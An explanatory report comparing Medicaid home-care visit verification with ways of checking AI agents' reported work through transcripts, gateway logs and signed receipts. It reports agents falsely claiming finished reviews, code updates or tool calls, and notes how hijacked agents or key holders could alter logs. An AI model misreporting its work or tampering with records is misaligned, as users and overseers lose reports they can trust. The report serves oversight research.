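# Verifying That AI Agents Did the Work They Report: Lessons from Electronic Visit Verification in Home Care

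## What has to be checked when work is done out of sight

Verifying reported work means comparing a worker's account of a job with other evidence that the job took place. It is needed when whoever pays for the work or relies on it cannot watch it being done. Home care for elderly and disabled people is a long-standing example, and AI agents built on language models are a recent one.

A home care aide bills for a Tuesday visit from eight to ten in the morning and reports that she helped a client wash, dress and eat breakfast. The public insurer that will pay the bill had nobody in the house. Similarly, a user asks an AI agent to check a hundred contracts for a faulty clause, and the agent replies that it reviewed every file and found two problems. The user did not see which files it opened. The insurer will pay the bill and the user will sign the contracts based on these reports.

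US home care programmes have dealt with this problem for decades, and in 2016 Congress required states to verify publicly funded visits electronically. Their experience is useful to anyone building similar checks for AI agents, though home care workers and AI agents differ in important ways.

### Personal care under Medicaid

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states share its cost, and the states run it day to day. Its coverage includes personal care services, which are non-medical help at home with daily activities such as bathing, dressing and eating. According to Burns, Wolk and O'Malley Watts (2026), in *Medicaid’s Home Care Support for Family Caregivers in 2025*, 5.1 million people use some form of Medicaid home care, and Medicaid paid for two-thirds of US home care spending in 2023.

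The state approves a plan for how much help a client should get. A care agency hires, trains and pays the aide, the aide tells the agency what she did, and the agency sends the state a claim for payment. Under the alternative, self-direction, the client picks and manages the aide, who may be a friend or relative. An aide without an agency sends her claims to the state herself. GAO's *Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2016), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that payment often depends on the duration of the care. Reporting an extra half hour can therefore bring in more money, and the client, who might notice the missing half hour, does not pay for it.

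If a home care aide leaves work undone, nobody else is likely to notice. *Vulnerabilities and Mitigation Strategies in Medicaid Personal Care Services*, from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warns of aides working in clients' homes without direct supervision. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) observes that these clients may be less able than others to speak up for themselves.

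Without an electronic system, the evidence for a visit was typically a paper timesheet. According to an audit by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), West Virginia had care agencies fill in a monthly sheet with each day's hours and tasks, which a nurse then signed. Other states asked the client to sign. In both cases, the times came from the aide. Texas officials told GAO that aides could easily put down their scheduled hours instead of the hours they worked. A second signature helps only if the signer is independent of the aide, and HHS OIG reported in 2012 that the most common frauds in personal care were conspiracies between aides and clients.

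Claims sent to the state could leave out basic facts about the care. Some states accepted one claim for a whole week or month without the dates of the visits, so nobody could check whether the client had been in hospital on the day of a visit. HHS OIG found 871 paid claims in four states for more than 24 hours of care in a day to a single person. According to GAO's *Medicaid* (2017), personal care claims from 2012 that did not identify the caregiver totaled $4.9 billion.

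### AI agents and the traces they leave

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions requested in that text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from its harness (the software that supplies instructions, tools and permissions) and from its environment (the files, accounts or websites on which the system acts).

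In the contracts example, the model first writes a request to list the folder. The harness runs the request and returns a hundred file names. The model then requests files one at a time, receiving the text of each, until it stops and writes a closing message. Each request to outside software, with its inputs and the result returned, is a tool call. The full sequence of messages, calls and results is the transcript. The closing message is the final report, which is often all the user reads. The end state is the condition of the files, accounts or databases after the agent has finished.

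An AI agent's final report can differ from the actual result of its work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the booking database holds a reservation.

A booking is easy to check in this way because it leaves a result to inspect. The hundred contracts look the same whether or not the agent read them, so the checker needs the transcript. Much of an aide's work is also hard to check afterward. An inspector who visits in the evening may find the kitchen still clean but cannot tell when the client had breakfast or who made it. Both fields therefore rely on records made during the work.

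Zhu and Cai use the word "verifiable" only when evidence outside the model's own account can establish success, compliance with the rules and important side effects. An agent's final report alone does not meet that standard, and neither does an aide's handwritten timesheet.

### Four questions about any report of work

A checker with a report and some records can ask four separate questions:

1. Did the event happen?
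2. Was it the event claimed, with the right person, place and object?
3. Was the work complete, and was it good?
4. Is anything missing from the record?

A phone record of an aide arriving at 8:02 and leaving at 9:58 shows that something happened at those times, but not that the aide was holding the phone or that it was in the client's home. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in software work. An agent merged changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the upload went to the project's main repository, and the change request the user wanted updated drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the request was not updated.

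Even if the right aide was in the right home, the two time stamps don't show what she did between them. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), from a commission that advises Congress, mentions an Ohio case in which the client had ended the visit but the aide stayed clocked in until the end of the shift. Judging whether the work was complete also requires a standard, which for an aide is the client's approved plan. ASPE's *Did They or Didn't They* (2013), a brief from the federal health department's planning office, discourages states from treating payments as confirmation of service, because this skips comparing the plan with what the client received.

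An agent's work has to be checked against the user's request. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents folders of files to review and counted a file as touched if the agent received even one line unique to it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent covered less than half of the lines. Agents that had received all the relevant lines still failed to report a planted defect about one time in six. When the task is to change files, an agent can leave the work slightly unfinished. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) relays a complaint from a user who found that, despite the agent's report, one of 15 files lacked its update because the new function existed but nothing called it.

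A record can leave events out even when every entry in it is accurate. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows the distinction in auditing standards between occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that every event was recorded. A half-finished bath is a fault in the work, not in the completeness of the record. A log of five genuine emails cannot rule out a sixth that the agent sent by another route. To check for one, the checker needs an independent record, such as the mail server's log. In home care, a list of the visits that took place doesn't show that an aide missed a client's Thursday visit unless someone compares it with the schedule.

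Gaps in the record can also count against an honest worker. An aide's phone may lose its signal, or an agent may hand part of the reading to a subagent, a second agent working under it with a separate log. Smyth and colleagues had to gather the subagents' logs before they could tell which files had gone unread.

### Lying, error and unsupported assertion

An aide who bills for a visit she never made is lying. An aide who writes Tuesday's hours in Wednesday's row has made an error. An aide who made the visit but lost the timesheet is making an unsupported assertion. Her assertion is true, but the payer cannot tell that from the missing timesheet.

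Official figures on home care mix all of these. An improper payment is any payment that broke a rule, whether or not anyone lied. GAO explains that the term includes underpayments, and that federal agencies must also count payments with too little documentation. So the federal estimate that about 6% of personal care payments in 2014 were improper is not an estimate of fraud. Most of the overpayments that HHS OIG auditors found involved missing documents, whereas investigators often prove fraud by showing that existing documents are false. In Washington State, HHS OIG sampled 100 beneficiary-months (each one client's care over one month) and found 24 in which individual providers had no timesheets to support the daily hours, though those clients may have received every hour of care.

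Agents produce the same mixture. Whether a language model can lie, in the sense of knowing one thing and meaning the user to believe another, is disputed, but a checker doesn't need to settle that question. Smyth and colleagues say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts work that the evidence in its own context contradicts, which can be judged without inferring intent. They distinguish this from omission, where the agent doesn't mention a gap, and from an open admission that the review was partial. The broader term "false completion claim" covers any statement by an agent that it did or finished something when the records or the outcome show otherwise, regardless of intent.

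An agent's unsupported claim can be harder to spot because it may turn out to be correct. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent said that a program "should start normally". That may have been true, but the agent's test had not exercised the program's actual services.

Zhao proposes three verdicts for a claim about an agent: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Lies and honest mistakes are both classed as contradicted, and claims without the necessary records are undecidable. A claim such as "I reviewed every file" is harder to support than to contradict, because support requires evidence about every file, while one unopened file is enough to contradict it. Zhao argues that even complete records can't establish intent. Intent matters when someone has to decide on the consequences of a false claim. An insurer can refuse to pay for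 a visit that never happened without knowing why the claim was false, but a prosecutor who alleges fraud has to prove more than that the claim was false.

### How the two cases differ

An aide depends on her wages, and a wrongly rejected visit record can cost her pay. *Payment Rates for Medicaid Home Care Ahead of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (Burns, Mohamed and O'Malley Watts, 2026) finds low wages, shortages and high turnover in the home care workforce. Location tracking exposes an aide's movements, and MACPAC reports concern about clients' privacy as well. She has legal rights that limit what an employer or a state may do to her. The threat of punishment can also deter her, and punishments can be heavy. HHS OIG cites the owner of a care agency who was sentenced to two years in prison and ordered to repay $656,876 for false and inflated claims.

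An AI agent has no wages to lose, but training shapes its conduct and may be part of the problem. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training rewards the appearance of finished work. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If that is right, the closest equivalent to a fine is changing what training rewards, and a developer who grades only final reports may get more convincing reports without getting more work done.

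An agent's work is also far easier to record than a home care aide's. A harness can keep every tool call, while few clients would accept a camera in the bathroom. But a transcript may contain the user's private data, and Zhao warns that an agent's actions may leave no record outside the agent's own log. Still, an experimenter can repeat an agent's task but not an aide's visit. Smyth and colleagues, for example, ran each review 20 times per model.

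The comparison between aides and agents is therefore an analogy, and anyone applying a lesson from home care to software should first check that the reason behind it holds for both. Two time stamps cannot show what happened between them, whoever did the work, so that lesson should hold for agents too. A finding that aides turn up more reliably when they lose pay for absences would depend on pay, which agents don't receive.

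## How a home-care visit is verified electronically

An electronic visit verification (EVV) system records the service provided in a home-care visit, who provided it, who received it, the location, the date, and the start and end times. A phone app, an automated telephone line or a small device in the client's home captures the times, and usually some evidence of the location, during the visit, replacing the aide's own timesheet.

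### From an Ohio patent to a federal requirement

In 1996, Michelle Boasten, a nurse in Akron, Ohio, patented the first electronic visit verification tool to combat fraud in home care, according to *Electronic Visit Verification* (2018), a report from NASUAD, the association of state agencies on aging and disabilities. For the next twenty years, federal law let states and care agencies choose whether to use the technology. In the simplest version, the aide calls an automated line from the client's telephone when she arrives and when she leaves.

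Meanwhile, federal inspectors kept finding payments without supporting records. As NASUAD recounts, HHS OIG reported in 2010 that no record existed for 2% of the personal care claims in an 11-month period. It published a broader report on the programme's weaknesses in 2012. In 2016 it complained that CMS had still not fully adopted OIG's recommendations, which included requiring every claim to identify the dates of service and the aide.

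Congress made both compulsory that December. Section 12006 of the 21st Century Cures Act, a broad health law, requires states to verify six facts electronically for Medicaid personal care visits to a client's home:

1. the type of service
2. the person receiving it
3. the date
4. the location
5. the person providing it
6. the times at which it began and ended

The Act also covers home health care, or skilled care such as nursing. Federal guidance exempts group homes with round-the-clock service because, MACPAC explains, one worker there may serve several people at once.

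In July 2018, Congress postponed the deadline for personal care by a year, from January 1, 2019 to January 1, 2020. The deadline for home health care stayed at January 1, 2023. A state could get up to one more year by showing that it had made a good-faith effort and faced unavoidable delays.

States that fail to comply lose part of their federal funding for the services concerned. For personal care, the cut in the federal share was 0.25 percentage points in 2020, 0.5 in 2021 and 0.75 in 2022, and has been 1 point since 2023. If a state spends $200 million a year on personal care and the federal government pays half, a one-point cut lowers the federal payment from $100 million to $98 million. Under the Act, the federal government also pays 90% of the cost of designing and installing a system run by or for the state, and 75% of the cost of operating it.

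These penalties fall on states. Each state sets its own penalties for care agencies, according to Terzaghi's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026), a presentation from a home care trade association.

### Checking in and checking out

In Colorado, the aide from the earlier example, who arrives at 8:02 on a Tuesday and leaves at 9:58, would follow the steps described in a federal audit, HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026).

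With the mobile app, the caregiver logs in at the client's home, selects the client and the service, and starts the visit. The app records the time and the phone's GPS coordinates. She then logs out and provides the care. Before leaving, she logs back in, opens the visit in progress, adds a note if needed, and ends the visit. The app records the time and location again. Federal guidance requires only the locations where the service begins and ends, so the app does not have to track her in between, even if she takes the client to the shops.

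The app can work without a mobile signal because many devices still receive GPS data and can upload the visit later. New Mexico gave care providers tablets that store several days of visits, so providers need an internet connection only once a week.

If the aide checks in by telephone instead, she calls the EVV system from the client's phone, and the system uses caller ID to match the number to a client. She enters her worker number, confirms the service, and calls again just before she leaves. A call from a landline is good evidence that somebody was in the home. But Colorado also accepts calls from cell phones if the care agency has listed the number in the client's profile. The state's data warehouse then fills in the client's home address unless someone enters another one, so the recorded address can come from the profile rather than the call.

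A third method uses a fixed device, a small code generator attached to something in the home, such as a drawer pull. The aide gets a one-time code from it when she arrives and another when she leaves, and enters both into the system. This suits homes without a landline, but like a landline, the device doesn't work for visits that start or end elsewhere.

All of these methods identify the aide by a login or a number, which she could give to someone else. Some vendors therefore add a biometric check, such as voice recognition, a fingerprint or a facial scan. This ties the check-in to a particular person but gives her less privacy. Some systems also collect the client's signature, and the care agency can follow up if it doesn't resemble earlier ones.

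| Method | Who controls the device | Who writes the record | What a genuine record establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app with GPS | Usually the aide; sometimes the agency leaves a tablet in the home | The app adds times and coordinates; the aide selects client and service | A device using the aide's login was near those coordinates at the start and end |
| Call identified by caller ID | The client, for a landline; whoever carries it, for a cell phone | The telephone system adds times and the number; the aide enters her worker number and the service | Someone using the aide's number called from a registered phone at those times |
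| Fixed device | Nobody in particular; it stays in the client's home | The device generates the codes; the aide enters them | Someone obtained codes from that device at the start and end |
| Manual entry | No device is involved during the visit | The care agency, from the aide's account | The aide or agency reported a visit with these details |

None of these records shows that the client had a bath. The "type of service" is a broad category that the aide selects or confirms. In Missouri, visits for some services stay incomplete until someone enters the duties performed, according to *QuickGuide Missouri EVV Aggregation* (2026), a guide from the vendor HHAeXchange. A checker can compare those duties with the client's care plan, but they are still self-reported and have less support than the visit times.

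### Geofences and location error

Software can draw a circle around the client's address, called a geofence, and flag any check-in with a GPS reading outside it. The radius matters because a GPS reading can be some distance from the phone's true position, especially indoors.

Suppose the radius is 100 metres and a phone's reading can be off by up to 40 metres in any direction. An aide at the client's bedside will get a reading within 40 metres of the address, so she always passes. An aide in a car 80 metres away will get a reading between 40 and 120 metres from the address, so she may pass too. A phone always passes if it is closer than the radius minus the error (here 60 metres), and always raises a flag if it is farther away than the radius plus the error (140 metres). Between those distances, the result depends on the reading.

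Shrinking the radius to 30 metres would flag the car every time, since its reading is never closer than 40 metres. But it would also flag the aide at the bedside whenever her reading drifted by more than 30 metres. A system that never flags an aide who is in the home needs a radius at least as large as the error, and that radius will also accept some phones that are outside. No radius can separate two apartments on different floors of the same building, because they have the same position on the map.

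A GPS reading far from the home can also be legitimate. Colorado allows care in the community, such as at a doctor's appointment, at church or in a park, and the agency can enter the alternate location afterward. One care agency told the auditors that GPS flags were its most common issue and that it had to deal with each one.

Colorado does not require agencies to clear these flags. Its officials told HHS OIG that the coordinates alone satisfy the Act's location requirement. HHS OIG disagreed, arguing that the visit's location remains unverified without a review. The coordinates do record where the phone was, but if it was three miles from the client's home, only a further check can distinguish a trip to the doctor from a visit that didn't happen.

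### Exceptions, corrections and manual entries

An exception is a flag on a visit record with missing or conflicting data. In Colorado, the exceptions that an agency must correct include an unknown client, an unknown employee, a missing check-in or check-out, a phone number that doesn't match the client, and a missing service. If Tuesday's aide forgets to check out, her visit has no end time and cannot support a claim until somebody adds the end time.

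The care agency usually corrects a visit record that has a gap or an error. To add a missing time, for example, an employee opens the record, enters the time and picks a reason code, which is a standard explanation from a fixed list. Colorado's codes include one for staff who forgot to clock in or out and another for a wrongly captured location. The visit counts as verified once the agency has resolved every exception the state requires it to.

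Sometimes the system captures nothing about a visit, for example because the client's phone is out of order or the aide has no mobile device. The aide then gives the details to the agency, which types in the whole visit. In Colorado, the agency must mark the visit with the code for manual entry and write the location in a notes field, although the field accepts any text. Texas HHSC's *Electronic Visit Verification Policy Handbook* requires agencies to keep supporting service records that show the actual times in and out, the names of the client and the aide, and whether the visit took place at home or in the community.

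These procedures protect honest aides from losing pay over a dead battery, but they also bring back the weakness of the paper timesheet. HHS OIG's view is that a manual entry cannot count as electronic verification of the six facts, and its Colorado sample contained many manual entries.

In this field, "verified" therefore means only that a visit has all the required data and no unresolved exceptions. A manual entry can be verified this way, but it would fail Zhu and Cai's stricter standard for AI agents, which calls for outside evidence.

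### Matching the visit to the claim

The agency still has to bill the state separately. The EVV record and the claim reach the state's payment system by different routes.

In many states, the record first goes to an aggregator, a central database that collects visits from every EVV system in use. A state needs one if it lets care agencies or insurance plans choose the software, but not if it runs its own system or requires a single vendor, because all visits are then already in one place. Colorado and Missouri have an open model, in which the state provides or supports a common platform and agencies may use their own software if it sends its data to the aggregator.

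The payment system then looks for a visit matching the claim. Colorado compares the care agency's identification number, the client's number, the type of service and the date. MassHealth's *Massachusetts* (2026), a set of training slides from that state's Medicaid programme, also lists the amount of care, measured in 15-minute units for many services. The claim must not contain more units than the visit.

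Massachusetts converts minutes into units by rounding the total length of the visit. A visit needs at least 8 minutes for one unit, 23 for two, 38 for three, and so on in steps of 15. The Tuesday visit lasted 116 minutes, more than the 113 needed for eight units, so it supports a claim for the full two hours. If the aide had left four minutes earlier, at 9:54, the visit would have yielded seven units and a claim for eight would not have matched.

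The visit record must name an aide, but the match uses the agency's number, not the aide's. The clock times don't have to agree with anything on the claim, as long as the date is right and the visit is long enough. A successful match therefore shows that the agency's bill is consistent with a visit record, and anything wrong with the record carries over to the bill.

A real visit can also fail to match a claim. In an example from MassHealth, an agency submits a claim on January 24 for a January 10 visit, but its software vendor doesn't deliver the visit record until January 31, so the claim has no record to match. Other common causes are wrong service codes and uncleared exceptions. Night shifts need special handling because claims go by date. A visit from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. must be split at midnight into one record with four units and another with eight.

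When a claim doesn't match a visit, the state's payment rules determine what happens next. Under a soft edit, the state pays the claim and reports the mismatch to the agency. Under a hard edit, it automatically denies any claim with no matching visit. Massachusetts has designed a gentler version, which suspends an unmatched claim for 30 days. During that time, the agency can correct the visit or the claim, and the system retries the match every week. If the mismatch remains, the state may deny the claim.

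### What states decide for themselves

The Act specifies the six facts and leaves most of the design to the states, including whether to use GPS. Texas captures coordinates only for visits recorded with the mobile app, so a visit recorded by landline has an address but no GPS reading. An agency that runs its own approved system in Texas has to offer the app.

States also differ on whether to exempt caregivers who live with the client. The idea of a visit doesn't fit their work well because nobody arrives or leaves. Ohio exempts approved live-in caregivers, but Texas doesn't. Missouri doesn't exempt them either, according to the *Provider Notice* (2026) from Home State Health, an insurance plan that handles Medicaid claims there.

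When HHS OIG audited Colorado, the state's system did not limit how often an agency could use manual entries. In Texas, manual entries lower an agency's compliance score. Terzaghi reports that CMS advised Maine in 2026 to investigate care providers with unusually high numbers of manual or adjusted visits.

Massachusetts sets a minimum share of visits that must be "auto-verified", meaning the record was complete without any later entry or edit by the agency. The first threshold for home health agencies was 30% by December 5, 2025, according to the Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts' *MassHealth Announces Key Updates Affecting Home Health Agencies* (2025). It rose to 40% by March 31, 2026, and then to 50%, according to a later notice from the alliance. Under the 40% threshold, an agency could enter or edit up to 60% of its visit records itself and still comply.

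The hard edits that Massachusetts plans to introduce do not distinguish between visits an agency entered by hand and visits captured by a phone. Either kind can match a claim if the record is complete. An agency can lose payment because of a hard edit, but the edit tests only whether a record exists and agrees with the bill. The auto-verification threshold is the rule that addresses how the record was created.

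### The move to hard edits in 2026

Now that the Act's deadlines have passed, CMS has been encouraging states to adopt hard edits. Terzaghi lists Texas, Ohio and North Carolina among the states that have them. The Ohio Department of Medicaid introduced its denials in six phases. It started with home health claims in March 2025 and planned to finish by the end of March 2026. According to KFF, HHS OIG has begun studying how complete the states' EVV data are and how states use them.

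Official documents and notices give several starting dates for Missouri because they refer to different events. *HCBS Provider Town Hall* (2025), a presentation for care agencies, lists launches in November 2021 for personal care and May 2023 for home health care, which appear to be when agencies had to start using EVV. A soft launch of claim matching followed on January 7, 2026.

Denials began with personal care and related services for older and disabled people. Missouri Department of Social Services' *EVV Claims Validation* applied denials to care given on or after April 1, 2026, and warned agencies that payments would be affected from April 24. Agencies could correct and resubmit rejected claims. MO HealthNet (2026), the state's Medicaid programme, confirmed that denials for home health care started on June 1. A further phase will cover services for people with developmental disabilities.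 MMAC (2026), the state's Medicaid audit unit, had earlier announced no date for that phase.

Insurance plans in Missouri have their own timetable. Home State Health set September 21, 2026, as the start of its denials. The state's first denials came on April 1, 2026. Home State Health's notice says the state "began requiring EVV" on that date, but the requirement is older.

Massachusetts has moved more slowly. It introduced soft edits in October 2025 and scheduled hard edits for July 2026, according to MassHealth's *Massachusetts Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Hard Edits Cheat Sheet*. The plan covers home health care, group adult foster care and two programmes for people with brain injuries or leaving institutions, where the state pays agencies directly. In June 2026 MassHealth postponed the start to September. It considered most agencies ready but was waiting for technical changes to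 its own systems, including how they handle overnight shifts. A month later, MassHealth's *Massachusetts* (2026), the slides for the next training session, listed the date as still to be confirmed.

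## How an AI agent's actions are logged and attested

Different parties can record an AI agent's actions in several places. Some sign their entries, so readers can later tell who made an entry and whether anyone has changed it. An attestation is a signed statement that something happened or that certain software was running, made by a party or device whose key others can check.

Suppose an office manager uses an AI agent run by an outside vendor, the operator. She asks the agent to email a signed lease to the landlord, and a minute later it replies that it has done so.

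### Five records of one email

The agent's reply is the weakest evidence. A language model can produce that sentence whether or not it called the email tool.

The transcript is stronger evidence than the agent's reply because the harness, not the model, records it. If the agent never called the email tool, the transcript normally contains no such call, even if the agent reports sending an email.

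Products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect these records from inside the agent's own process. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that a hijacked agent could corrupt the records, and that the operator could rewrite them before the user sees them. That matters if the office manager distrusts the vendor, but if she only worries that the model made something up, an ordinary transcript will usually show whether it did.

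Some operators also route an agent's calls through a gateway, a separate program that logs each one. Zhao counts a log as independent if its writer is outside the agent's control and accurately records what passes through. A checker can compare the gateway log with the transcript to find emails in the transcript that were never sent and sent emails that the transcript omits. The gateway log does not show whether anyone approved sending the lease. It also belongs to the operator, who is in a similar position to a care agency correcting its own visit records.

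*Mandato* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks each call against a digitally signed mandate before letting it through. It sets targets for later tests. The gateway should delay 95% of automatically approved calls by no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time. The log should contain every call that reaches an outside service, even when testers restart the gateway or disable the service that makes its decisions.

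The email provider can issue its own receipt for the agent's request, recording, for example, that at 2:14 p.m. it accepted a message to the landlord's address with a particular file attached. The provider handled the request itself and usually has little to gain from making the agent or the vendor look good.

Finally, someone can inspect the end state by opening the sent folder or asking the landlord. Only the landlord's mailbox can show that the right file arrived. A message in the sent folder doesn't show who sent it, and an empty folder could mean someone deleted the message.

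### Hashes, signatures and tamper-evident logs

Several techniques help a reader check the integrity of a record, meaning that nobody has altered it since it was written.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, turns the lease into a string of 64 characters. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. The function is designed to stop anyone from finding a second file with the same hash. A receipt can therefore identify the lease without containing any of its text, and the office manager can hash her own copy and compare the two strings.

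A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software combines the private key with the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact data. The check shows which key signed the data, but the checker needs another source to learn whose key it is and whether the signed statement is true.

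Signing each receipt separately does not protect a log against deletions, because removing one receipt leaves the others valid. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a format that links the receipts in a hash chain. Each receipt contains the hash of the whole line before it, including that line's signature.

Suppose the agent opens the lease (receipt 1), emails it to a wrong address (receipt 2) and then emails it to the landlord (receipt 3). An outsider who deletes receipt 2 breaks the chain, because the hash in receipt 3 no longer matches the receipt before it. But the holder of the signing key could delete receipt 2 and sign a new receipt 3 that links directly to receipt 1, and the chain would pass. Anyone could delete receipt 3, because the remaining chain would still be valid. Sahu acknowledges both weaknesses and adds that the times come from the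 signer's own clock and that the chain omits any actions the signer never recorded.

A shortened or rewritten chain can be detected only if someone outside holds a copy of its latest hash. A transparency log, a public record that lets entries be added but not removed, can hold these hashes for many parties at once. Its software hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Independent organizations called witnesses also sign the root, so the log's operator can't replace it unnoticed.

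This structure, a Merkle tree, also lets a checker confirm with little computation that an entry is in the log. For a log of a million entries, the checker needs only about 20 hashes to recompute the root from one receipt. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, works this way.

### Receipts signed on the operator's side

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a system that issues a receipt for every tool call. For the emailed lease, the receipt would contain:

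1. an identifier for the action
2. the name of the tool
3. a hash of the arguments (the recipient, message and attachment)
4. a hash of the result that the tool returned
5. the time
6. a digital signature

When an agent calls an email tool, a wrapper between the agent and its tools intercepts the request, hashes the arguments and forwards the request to the tool. The wrapper also hashes the response. A separate program signs a receipt for the call with its private key, and the system adds the receipt to a log. The signing program rejects calls to tools that the agent has not declared.

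To check the agent's claim, the office manager would find the receipt, verify its signature, hash the email she expected and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. A match would show that the agent passed exactly that email to the tool. She would still need the tool's original response to learn whether the email went out, because the receipt contains only a hash of that response.

Gupta's system also uses small models and fixed rules to check the log against a written specification of what the agent may do. These checks can trigger a demand for an explanation or a pause in the agent's work. Over 150 test runs, the full system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a rule violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Without the receipts, detection took 13.4 seconds longer. Gupta reports that the system adds less than 6.5% to running time.

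These results call for caution because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent. The improvement in detection time over the log monitor is 12.4% in the text, but 45% when calculated from the times in the table. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table. The results also may not apply to false reports of finished work, because the experiment measured how fast the system caught forbidden actions, and a false report may not involve one.

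*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system designed to address false statements in an agent's reply. The harness runs each tool call and signs a receipt. It then gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. The receipt contains hashes, the number of results, and a few facts extracted from the output, such as a sender's name.

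The agent writes its reply and labels the source of each claim, such as tool output, an inference, or outside information. A checking program then looks up the receipts the reply cites. If the agent says it emailed the lease but cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the program flags the tool call as fabricated. If the agent reports finding five leases but the receipt lists three, the program flags the count.

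Basu tested this on 1,800 written scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, with simulated tool outputs. The agent's reply was correct in 600 of them, and the other 1,200 each contained one planted error, with 200 of each type.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
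| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A citation of a page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught only 45% of the errors, and a trained classifier caught 68%. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

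Basu concedes that real errors may be subtler than the planted ones, that the receipts can miss a misleading paraphrase, and that a faulty tool produces a valid receipt for wrong data. The method also relies on the model to include the labels in its replies, and between 85% and 92% of replies had them, depending on the model.

The signing method limits who can use the receipts. Basu uses HMAC, in which one secret key both makes and checks signatures, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. The signature formula also omits the result count and the extracted facts, although the paper's text says that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A checker who has the tool's original output can still check the count and facts against it, because the formula includes that output's hash.

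Basu's receipts can expose fabricated tool calls because the model never has the signing key. But as Figuera points out, they can't protect the office manager from a dishonest vendor, because the vendor controls the signing software. Gupta's design has the same weakness if the vendor runs the signing program.

Checking receipts takes little time compared with repeating the work. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) measured a different format, with receipts of 1,876 bytes. Checking a record's integrity took 0.47 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent's task took 16.88 seconds, but the integrity check shows only that the record is intact.

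### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera's protocol, Sello, gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call. In the lease example, that is the email provider.

The agent needs an authorization token, a kind of digital pass, to use the email service. Under Sello, this token also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, here the office manager. Anyone can encrypt data with that key, but only her private key can decrypt it. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so the agent cannot swap in a different key.

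When the agent asks the email service to send the lease, the service takes these steps:

1. It checks the token's signature and reads the owner's encryption key.
2. It sends the email, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
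6. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.

The office manager can later reconstruct what the agent did:

1. She hashes the token and asks the log for every entry labelled with that hash.
2. She checks that each entry names the log it came from, and that its proof of inclusion matches the root signed by the witnesses.
3. She looks up the email service's public key in a registry and verifies the signature.
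4. She decrypts the receipt and compares it with the agent's report.

She doesn't have to trust the agent or the vendor at any of these steps. The log can be public because the receipts are encrypted, although outsiders can still see which service signed an entry and which token it relates to. Unlike Gupta's receipt, Sello's receipt directly records whether the request succeeded, failed or was refused.

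Figuera timed the protocol on an Apple M2 laptop. Creating a receipt typically took the service 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took the owner 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the email. Checking a day's 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of computing time. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures leave out network delays. A service could avoid slowing the agent by submitting its receipts in the background.

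Figuera acknowledges the protocol's weaknesses, the most basic of which is suppression. An agent that contacts no participating service generates no receipts, so the owner cannot tell whether it was idle or acting elsewhere. A missing receipt for the lease would be evidence against the agent only if the email provider reliably issued one for every message.

The log can also withhold receipts. A proof of inclusion shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every matching receipt. The first version of Sello uses Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures, which may need extra infrastructure to support searching by token hash.

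A service that colludes with the operator can sign false receipts. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services involved in the same action, but sending one email may involve only one. An owner who loses her private key can no longer read her past receipts.

A service that issues receipts bears the cost, while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that regulation, payment systems that require receipts, or customers willing to pay for them might change this. Electronic visit verification was also optional until Congress required it.

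Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none of them has the receiving service hold the signing key. But the paper also describes a version of Signet, one of the seven, in which a tool server signs responses with its own key. Service-side signing is therefore less novel than the comparison suggests, though Signet lacks Sello's public log and its separate encryption key for the owner.

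### What trusted hardware can attest

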